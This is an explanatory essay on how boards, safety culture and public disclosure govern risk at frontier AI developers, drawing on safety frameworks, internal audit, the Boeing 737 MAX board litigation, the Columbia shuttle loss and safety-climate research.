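# Board Oversight, Safety Culture and Public Disclosure in Frontier AI Companies

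## What boards, culture and disclosure do in risk governance

Risk governance is how a company settles who makes decisions about risk, who challenges them, who checks them and who is told about them. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have practised it for decades. It has become a public concern in artificial intelligence because of frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of the possible harms would fall on people who have no dealings with these companies. These harms include attacks with biological or chemical weapons that a model helped someone make, large cyberattacks, and a loss of human control over the models.

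A frontier developer usually publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more companies agreed to publish one by February 2025 (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues later counted twelve published frameworks.

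The core of a framework is usually a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will either have certain protections in place or hold the model back. In an example with made-up numbers from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must reach a specified level of security against theft of the model, so that the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays below 1 per cent. The 60 per cent is the threshold of a "key risk indicator", the security level is the threshold of a "key control indicator", and the 1 per cent ceiling is the company's risk tolerance. Any two of these values determine the third. Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet calculate these links with much rigour, so people have to rely partly on judgement.

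Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four components. Three of them, risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, produce the list of dangers, the thresholds and the protections. The fourth, risk governance, establishes "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". Older frameworks tend to include governance in planning, but Campos and colleagues treat it separately because AI had little regulation and immature risk practices when they wrote. Governance also matters because a pause in development would be very expensive for a company. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people involved therefore have strong incentives to conclude that their safety measures are adequate.

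### The six parts

SaferAI, the French non-profit organisation behind both the Campos and the Stelling studies, splits risk governance into six parts.

Senior managers make the decisions that create or reduce risk. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have a named owner among these managers. They also want a management risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions and a fast way to escalate changes in the level of risk. Risk specialists advise and challenge the managers, typically under a chief risk officer who answers for the process but owns none of the risks, since nobody can be relied on to challenge their own decision. Independent auditors test whether the controls work. Campos and colleagues expect that without such checks, risk processes will decay until they are "purely performative".

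In board oversight, a company's directors supervise senior management's risk decisions and are responsible for looking beyond the next launch. Culture matters because people several levels below senior management create and notice much of the risk. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that shape how people treat safety when it conflicts with other aims. It includes the tone from the top, meaning how leaders show staff through words and actions how much risk is acceptable, and a speak-up culture, in which staff can report concerns without retaliation and expect an answer. External transparency is the disclosure of risks, governance arrangements and incidents to the public, governments or other companies.

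The next nine cases concern board oversight, culture and transparency. Senior management comes under pressure from directors through board oversight, from staff through culture, and from outsiders through transparency. Audit matters to all three, mostly because it provides facts that management has not filtered.

### Directors, executives and auditors

Executives run a company from day to day. Its board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and answers to shareholders for the result. An executive can also be a director, as chief executives often are. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its management.

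In March 2026, COSO, an American private-sector body that writes guidance on internal control, issued twelve non-binding principles for boards (COSO, 2026). As summarised in Protiviti's *COSO's guiding principles for board oversight* (2026), the principles say that directors should have varied skills and be independent of management, and that the board should be responsible for overseeing risk management, for modelling ethical conduct and for complete, accurate and timely disclosure. The link between boards, culture and disclosure is therefore ordinary corporate doctrine and is not specific to AI companies.

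A board does much of its work through committees. Each is a small group of directors who study one subject closely and report to the full board, with powers set by a written charter. COSO's draft *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) describes the usual American pattern of one committee for audit, one for pay and one for nominating directors. The audit committee generally takes on risk as well, unless the company has a separate board risk committee, as many financial firms do. COSO later withdrew the draft, as Nicodemus reports in *COSO withdraws draft corporate governance framework due to shifting regulations*.

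The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the executives they supervise. Those executives know more than the board does, and Schuett observes that they may tell it what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem.

The three lines model is the standard approach to risk governance in large companies, especially in finance. At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers and product managers who train and release models and are responsible for the resulting risks. The second line would be the risk specialists who advise and challenge them. The third would be internal audit, a company unit independent of management that tests risk controls and reports to the board. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body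 for internal auditors, which revised it in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* are now addressed mainly to the board. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure did not change.

Under this division, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that assessment. Schuett argues that frontier developers badly need internal audit because the people who build a model often also test it and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of results, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its framework. Employees could also bring them concerns too sensitive to take outside the company.

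Schuett identifies three limits of internal audit. First, it can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months more, though Schuett thinks such a delay could benefit the company as well as society. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, whatever the formal reporting lines. Third, few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Capture seems the most serious of these, because a captured audit unit falsely reassures directors about reports they ought to doubt. It is the main reason for adding external audit, in which an outside body checks either whether staff followed procedure or whether the controls work. Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett had no such evidence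 for AI developers, because none of them appeared to have an internal audit function to study.

### One warning, from the test bench to the public

A hypothetical case illustrates what written rules can do and what they leave to people. A developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its framework contains the hacking rule described above, under which a model that reaches 60 per cent may not be released or trained further until security improves. The improvements would take two months. The model scores 52 per cent on the official test. An engineer investigating an unrelated fault then happens to run it with better software tools and more time, and it scores 63 per cent.

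So far only the engineer knows about the result. The framework can require the company to test at fixed intervals and to push the model as hard as a capable attacker would. It can also provide an anonymous reporting channel and forbid retaliation. But no rule prompted the engineer's extra run or settles whether a result from outside the official procedure is worth a quarrel with colleagues who have worked towards the launch for months. Campos and colleagues expect staff to discover some new dangers by chance, as this engineer did. They also warn that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news up and hold bad news back, so the people at the top see only a fraction of the information they need. Schuett imagines a harsher version of this case, in which the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

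Suppose the engineer reports the result anyway. The risk team then has to interpret the 63 per cent figure. Written rules can separate this team from the people who built the model, set a deadline, require a written assessment and bring in outside experts to vet the test method, but they can't settle what an ambiguous result means. The extra tools may resemble what a criminal group would use, or they may be more than any attacker could afford. A team that expects trouble for bad news can choose the second interpretation, which is technically defensible, and stay with 52.

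The assessment then goes to the executive who decides on releases. A tightly written framework names that person, specifies which score counts when two conflict, and makes the delay automatic. Many frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify major steps such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording allows the executive to release on schedule without breaking any rule. The outcome then depends on how the executive weighs a missed launch against a danger that nobody can quantify, and on what happened to the last executive who missed a launch.

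Before the launch, the board risk committee reviews the decision. The framework can give committee members the right to see the full assessment, require them to meet before the release date, and let them reverse the executive's decision. But they have only a few hours, and management wrote the papers they review. If the summary reads "below threshold", a director will learn of the second score only by asking how hard the testers pushed the model, or from an internal auditor who has read the test logs. Even then, the directors must be willing to overrule an executive they appointed and probably like.

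Law or policy can set what a company's report on a newly released model must contain, when it is due and who receives it. It can also require the company to send a fuller version to a government body when publishing the details might help attackers. But someone in the company still chooses whether to write that the model scored 52 per cent, or that it scored 52 per cent under the standard procedure and 63 per cent with better tools. Both statements are true, but readers of the shorter one cannot find out about the higher score unless an outside tester had access to the model and was free to publish.

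People could follow the letter of the framework at every stage and the warning could still get lost, which is why a framework may depend on organisational culture to be effective. The story is invented, so it shows only that such a failure is possible, but the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is evidence of a real one. Well-drafted rules can reduce this dependence on culture. If the framework had required every test run, official or not, to reach the board committee unedited, the committee would have seen the 63 per cent figure despite a timid risk team and a hurried executive, and people after the engineer would have needed much less courage to pass on the warning.

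### A yardstick for real companies

The places where the warning could fail translate into a list of needs.

| Part of risk governance | What it needs | What to look for in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Information | Directors receive test results and dissenting views from someone other than the executives who want the release |
| | Expertise | Some directors understand the tests well enough to question them |
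| | Independence | The directors who review a decision have no material tie to the company or its management |
| | Time | The review comes before the decision takes effect and lasts long enough to be more than a formality |
| | Power | The board can stop or reverse a decision, and directors who do so keep their seats |
| Culture | Leaders' example | Leaders accept delay or expense for the sake of safety, and staff see them do it |
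| | Incentives | Pay, promotion and deadlines do not punish the bearer of bad news |
| | Safe reporting | Staff can raise a concern without retaliation and get an answer |
| Disclosure | Content | Reports cover risks, governance arrangements and incidents, including results that embarrass the company |
| | Audience | The information reaches people who can act on it |
| | A means of checking | Outsiders have enough access to test the claims and may publish what they find |

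No company can fully achieve all of these, because some of them conflict. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to question a test have worked for the companies that build them, so a board that gains expertise tends to lose some independence. Detailed disclosure of a dangerous capability may help people who want to misuse it.

Evidence is also limited, because outsiders mostly see documents. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company with few public commitments may have stronger or weaker internal governance than one with many. Several items in the table, including the example leaders set and directors' willingness to use their power, become visible only when someone has to make a decision that requires a sacrifice.

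## Boeing and the 737 MAX: a board without safety reports

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. After the second crash, regulators grounded the model worldwide.

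Boeing's shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about the many American companies registered in that state. They brought a derivative suit, acting on the company's behalf, so any money recovered would go to the company. They had first used their legal right to inspect the company's books, which let them quote board minutes and management papers that outsiders rarely see. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that the claims against the directors could go ahead. At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' factual claims were true, and no trial tested them because the parties settled two months later.

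### What reached the directors

According to the account that the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted for this purpose, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda, and no rule required management to report on it. Directors received occasional reports, which contained good news or business strategy. Some managers had seen warning signs about the MAX before the first crash but did not pass them on to the board.

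The directors reacted slowly to the Lion Air crash. They did not ask management for information about it and first received some on 5 November, a week after the accident. They held a conference call on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, but attendance was optional. The directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own while regulators conducted theirs, and the second aircraft crashed the next month. Zurn inferred that the directors knew their oversight fell short, partly because they later took public credit for safety monitoring they had not done.

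Boeing's directors had the power to delay the aircraft or to press for its grounding after the Lion Air crash, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to do so and had set up no way to get it.

### The legal duty

Delaware's law on board oversight goes back to a case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid doctors for consulting and research, some of whom sent it patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Allen (1996), deciding *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, thought it very unlikely that a court would find a breach of duty. The board had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor, and lawyers had advised it that the contracts were legal. Failing to predict how badly things would turn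 out was not in itself a breach. But Allen also wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show a lack of good faith, and later judges based the modern duty on that sentence.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they fail altogether to set up a system that reports risks to them. They also breach it if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a "red flag", a clear warning of illegality or serious harm to the company. Both count as disloyalty to the company. A Delaware company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

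Such claims rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Three people died, and Blue Bell recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The company's managers had food safety manuals and government inspectors visited the plants, but the directors learned nothing from either. The law firm Willkie explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) that Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, and that the Supreme Court saw no good-faith effort by the board to oversee the company's critical compliance issue.

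Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. She found that the absence of a reporting system before the Lion Air crash supported one claim. She treated the crash as a red flag and found that the board's response to it supported another. The ruling was one of several in which the court held that independent directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, *Boeing*, 2021).

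Such claims remain very hard to win. Judges have called the theory behind them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law," a phrase that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* repeats while noting that the court had become more receptive in recent years. The law journal article *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) describes the theory's rise from the least relevant in corporate law to the most relevant. But in August 2026 the court threw out a second suit against Boeing's board. Under the opinion by Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, and even gross negligence is not enough. Since the claim belongs to the company, shareholders who have not asked the board to sue must first give specific reasons why its members could not judge such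 a request impartially.

### What the duty would ask of an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors owe this duty too. *Marchand* suggests that, at a minimum, the board or one of its committees would take explicit responsibility for catastrophic risk and discuss it at fixed intervals. Management would also have to report bad test results and serious incidents between meetings. The minutes would show what the directors asked and how they followed up, since shareholders may later read them. Beyond this minimum, directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits the business.

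In the earlier example, an engineer's unplanned test gave a score of 63 per cent, above the developer's own threshold. Directors who had never arranged to hear about such results could face a claim like the one against Blue Bell's board. So could directors who heard about the score, understood that the release would break the law and deliberately did nothing. But directors would probably be safe from such a claim if they had a working reporting system and the risk team kept the score out of it. The duty therefore gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but much less reason to find out whether staff trust it.

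The duty should arguably apply fully to AI. A developer that lists biological weapons and large cyberattacks in its own framework as possible results of its work can hardly treat them as minor concerns. Directors of an ice cream company must stay informed about contamination, and it would be odd to require less of directors overseeing a product that its makers consider more dangerous.

Delaware judges distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have broad freedom to decide which commercial risks are worth taking. Zurn quotes a 2023 ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Judges worry that, with hindsight, almost any decision that ended badly could look like disloyalty. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed federal safety rules. Where no such rules exist, a decision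 to release an AI model despite a worrying test result may count as a business judgement, however reckless it looks to outsiders.

In a 2022 case about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, the judge held that, without a legal obligation, how hard a company works to prevent crimes against itself is a matter of business risk. By the same logic, an AI developer's directors would be free to decide how well to protect a model from thieves. The judge conceded that, in an extreme case, directors who ignored a business risk could conceivably have acted in bad faith. A board that never discussed whether its product could help to kill thousands of people might qualify, but no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis alone.

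Legislation would change this more than a bolder reading of *Caremark* would. If a statute requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, knowingly breaching the framework breaks the law, and directors lose the protection they have for business decisions. A voluntary framework gives shareholders much weaker grounds for a claim, particularly if it is full of phrases like "may consider".

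Even then, the duty is a poor substitute for safety regulation. Directors owe it to the company, so people harmed by a model cannot use it to claim compensation. Shareholders normally sue after the company has suffered serious damage, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The warning must also resemble the disaster that follows, so a high score on a hacking test would be weak evidence in a suit over a biological attack.

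### The remedy and the door plug

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash. In March 2022, the court approved the settlement of the first lawsuit. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and made the committee part of a wider set of reforms. Boeing set up a product safety organisation that reports to the chief engineer and the committee. It promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and it separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

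These reforms gave the board much of what it had lacked in 2018. According to Zurn, the committee consisted of independent directors with relevant expertise and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Aircraft safety came up at every full board meeting. Management reported on debris left in aircraft, defective parts from suppliers, repairs to faulty work, missing records and retaliation against staff. It was also supposed to tell directors about major incidents within 24 hours where practicable.

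After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, convened the panel in March 2023. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. The panel had repeatedly asked Boeing for evidence that safety came before all other priorities, but the documents, surveys and interviews did not support the commitment Boeing described.

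Much of the trouble was in how Boeing handled employees' warnings. Boeing had a reporting programme called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter those reports in the company's safety system. Managers who set pay and promotions could also investigate complaints from their own part of the company, which made some staff afraid to complain. Employees who filed reports often never learned the outcome.

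The panel also looked at the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised this group to give commercial managers less opportunity to interfere, which the panel judged an improvement. But the new structure still allowed retaliation through salaries and through the ranking used to decide who is furloughed when work is short. Some of these employees told the panel that they still reported to their old supervisors despite the reorganisation.

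Executive pay had changed only a little. The FAA panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus award, or 5 percentage points of a total award of 116 per cent of target. Executives had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards, but a bonus formula like this gives them little financial reason to accept a costly delay.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel also found some progress. Training had become more practical each year, and staff volunteers were teaching colleagues how the safety system worked, but many employees doubted that the effort would last.

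By the time the report came out, Boeing had had another accident. On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets, and Boeing workers had removed the bolts to open the plug for the repair. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, getting a quality inspection or recording that they had opened it.

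This time the board reacted quickly. Its safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week, and arranged for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory. After the Lion Air crash, the directors had waited a week for management to give them any information. The regulator capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and an audit found 97 alleged breaches of the regulator's requirements at Boeing and Spirit. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, later described the production failures as symptoms of "systemic" problems.

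Shareholders sued again and lost. They argued that three years of reports to the board amounted to dozens of red flags. Zurn answered that the reports mostly described general manufacturing risks that management was trying to reduce, and that many had nothing to do with the door plug. She warned against treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. That seems right as a rule for personal liability, since otherwise directors would be safer knowing less. It also means a board can satisfy the law while workers at the factory keep making the mistakes described in the board's reports.

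Some of those reports described problems closely related to the eventual failure. Management told the board that employees were certifying production steps incorrectly, that the rate had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and that efforts to fix the problem had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The directors also learned that the FAA had sent notices about compliance problems, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the notices were about. To learn more, a director would have had to ask for the notices or ask why two years of corrective work had changed so little.

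Boeing did sometimes slow its production plans. In December 2022, management listed staffing, quality, the supply chain and the state of the factories as risks to its plans for the MAX, and moved its production targets back by several months. But the FAA panel found that while the company had detailed procedures for assessing the safety of product decisions, it had none for working out which business decisions affected safety. Such decisions include the speed of an assembly line and an AI company's choice of release date.

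One accident does not prove that the committee was useless. Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, and nobody knows how many defects the extra attention prevented. The panel did not investigate the door plug, so its findings on culture do not establish what caused the accident, but they do show how little a director can learn from a summary. On 7 December 2023, four weeks before the accident, management reported that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports than in 2022. The drop could mean that there were fewer hazards or that staff trusted the programme less. The panel's interviews make the second explanation plausible, and the panel recommended that Boeing have outside professionals assess its safety culture.

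## The loss of Columbia: why written rules depend on culture

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. After 16 days in orbit, Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February. Superheated air entered the wing through a hole in its front edge and melted the aluminium inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

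NASA's written rules said that no debris should come off the critical zone of the tank during launch, apart from normal wear caused by heat. But according to the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA had not met its debris requirements on a single mission. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. NASA knew it was breaching its own design rules and kept flying for 22 years.

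### How foam became routine

Under NASA procedure, when managers classified an event as an "in-flight anomaly", a specific part of the agency had to solve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-inch piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the struts that join the shuttle to the tank. Managers classified the loss as an anomaly and closed the case once workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam. Over the following years, staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights.

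In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, the ramp shed a 12-inch piece of foam that gouged the insulation on a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. Managers refused, for the first time after a foam loss from the ramp that they knew about. Instead, they gave the tank engineers an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, and later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. The programme's rules required pre-launch reviews to discuss unresolved anomalies but not unresolved actions, so the officials who cleared Columbia to fly could leave the foam out of their review without breaking any rule.

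The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped from one of Challenger's booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people gradually accept as normal something that is not supposed to happen.

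The process begins when something departs from the design. Engineers study it, conclude that the vehicle can tolerate the damage, and let the next flight go ahead. When that flight lands safely, they take this as evidence that they were right. They then compare the next case with previous ones instead of with the original requirement, so a slightly worse case also looks acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations.

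No single decision in such a series has to be reckless. Vaughan found that people at NASA had largely followed procedure, and the Columbia investigators likewise rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may kill. The investigators found an important difference in what engineers had written before each accident. Booster engineers had documented their growing worry before Challenger, but there was no similar record for foam. People had largely stopped worrying about foam, and a channel for reporting concerns is of little use when people no longer see a danger to report.

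### Three requests for pictures

The photo analysts spotted the strike on film the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the damage, and the analysts had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing from the military, which could photograph objects in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it.

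Engineers from NASA and its contractors meanwhile formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. On the sixth day of the flight they agreed that they needed pictures too. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin at NASA on behalf of his employees on the team. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired it, e-mailed his own department's managers to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

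Hale and Austin both contacted defence officials, and by the morning of the seventh day the military had started looking for suitable equipment. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group of managers in charge of the flight. Ham asked several of them whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and nobody did, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it, which ended the efforts Page and White had started.

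Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its experiments, and she believed nothing could be done about serious damage anyway. Managers also expected the pictures to be poor. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good they could be, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn.

Rocha's request also failed. He had sent it through the engineering department, so shuttle managers regarded it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. His manager replied that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside help. The team's other leader had heard that only a "mandatory need" would change this. When investigators later asked team members what that phrase meant, most of them shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could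 get the pictures they needed to assess it.

Rocha wrote another e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling the NASA posters that told staff, "If it's not safe, say so". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through another channel. Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would have to approve the request. Transcripts reported by Spaceflight Now show that the Mission Management Team never discussed the requests at its meetings.

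The engineers were also wrong. They concentrated on the tiles and paid little attention to the front edge of the wing, where the fatal hole was. They eventually told managers that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, and Rocha accepted that conclusion. But they still wanted the pictures, which could have corrected everyone's mistake.

They might also have saved the crew. NASA calculated after the accident that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February. Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until the 15th. The investigators considered a rescue difficult but feasible if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage might be catastrophic. A rescue would have required a flawless countdown and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam.

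### What the investigators meant by culture

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's "organizational culture and structure had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. It found that the agency relied on past success instead of running tests, and that organisational barriers kept safety information and dissenting opinions from the people who needed them. Safety staff attended the important meetings but asked few questions. Managers expected engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger, when a sound safety system would have required proof that it was safe. The board also blamed years of tight budgets and shifting political priorities, for which the White House and Congress shared responsibility.

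The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The Columbia investigators used a similar definition and added that leaders promote these attitudes and members internalise them.

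The group later had to correct its own account of Chernobyl. In 1986 it mostly blamed operators for breaking the rules. In 1992 it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and acknowledged that the rules at the time had allowed some of the actions it had criticised. An investigator who starts from people's behaviour can overlook a badly designed machine or a badly written rule.

### Where written rules run out

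The claim that a safety framework depends on culture combines several arguments, and better drafting answers some of them more fully than others.

People have to decide what a written rule covers. At NASA, an "accepted risk" was a known threat that managers considered tolerable, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that a known problem did not threaten the crew or vehicle. In 1992 two NASA offices closed the same case of foam loss under different labels. At a review in October 2002, officials insisted on "accepted risk", the more cautious label, but the next shuttle flew with the same foam design. The headquarters safety office had estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off the same place again, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten. Precise definitions reduce this problem, and phrases like "as appropriate" make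 it worse. But even with a numerical threshold, someone must decide honestly which flights to count.

Decision-makers also need to hear bad news, and a rule requiring staff to report it does not guarantee that it reaches them intact. So many engineers came to hear the Debris Assessment Team present its results that they lined the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes and stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later, a manager summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham turned the discussion to whether the damage would matter only for repairs after landing. The official minutes did not mention the debris. Members of the Debris Assessment Team later said they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. Managers said after the accident that engineers had a duty to speak up, and the investigators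 answered that leaders had a corresponding, perhaps greater, duty to make it possible. A framework can give engineers a direct line to the board, but how directors respond to unwelcome reports will affect whether engineers keep using it.

A deadline shows whether people will follow a rule that could slow them down. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and its credibility with Congress and the White House depended on meeting that date. This would take ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. The anomaly classification that managers refused in October 2002 could have delayed the next flight, which had to bring home a station crew approaching its 180-day limit in orbit. Senior officials denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the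 investigators found that the evidence supported the workforce. During Columbia's flight, most of Ham's questions about the foam were about its effect on the next launch.

The Mission Management Team was also supposed to meet every day during a flight, but met only five times in 16 days. An auditor could easily have caught the missed meetings, but would have struggled to show that the Node 2 date influenced how managers classified a piece of foam.

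Finally, some cases fall outside the rules because nobody foresaw them. An engineer estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which was meant mainly for small pieces of ice. NASA had checked it against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The team discounted the result because they knew that the formula usually overestimated damage from small objects, although nobody had shown that it also did so for large ones. The more experienced analysts at another Boeing site might have objected, but nobody consulted them.

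NASA had handled a similar debris strike better in 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. Film showed debris hitting Atlantis, and mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander said the shuttle looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". Columbia carried no such arm in 2003, but its managers also declined a spacewalk and pictures from outside the shuttle. The contrast suggests that people's readiness to investigate can change even when an organisation's basic task and hierarchy stay the same, though the shuttle programme had also lost staff and money between the two flights.

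Written rules help least with dangers that their authors did not foresee. A framework can cover such cases with a default, such as stopping until someone has shown that it is safe to continue. That would have reversed the burden of proof that defeated Rocha's team. But somebody has to recognise that the situation is new before the default can apply. In 2003, before the analysis was complete, a manager wrote a log entry comparing the strike with an earlier one.

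### What surveys can show

Columbia is one case, and hindsight makes it easy for investigators to pick out the warnings that mattered. Research on safety climate, which is how staff say their workplace treats safety, offers a broader test. Researchers survey workers on questions such as whether managers put safety before the schedule, then compare the answers with workers' behaviour and injuries. Meta-analyses combine the results of many such studies.

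*The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) found that a good safety climate had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with following safety rules and 0.5 with voluntary efforts to improve safety (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The relationship with accidents was weaker, at about 0.2. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) compared climate with personality, leadership and other factors, and found that the climate shared by a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

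The higher correlations probably exaggerate the effect. In many studies the same people rate their managers and report their own behaviour, so a worker who is generally content may rate both highly. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Many studies compare the current safety climate with injuries from previous months, and seeing a colleague get hurt can lower people's opinion of how management treats safety.

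Clarke found a consistent link between safety climate and accidents only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Those studies are more informative, so the result suggests that climate has some effect on accidents. But Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate and injuries can each affect the other, so a simple correlation overstates what a company would gain by improving its survey scores.

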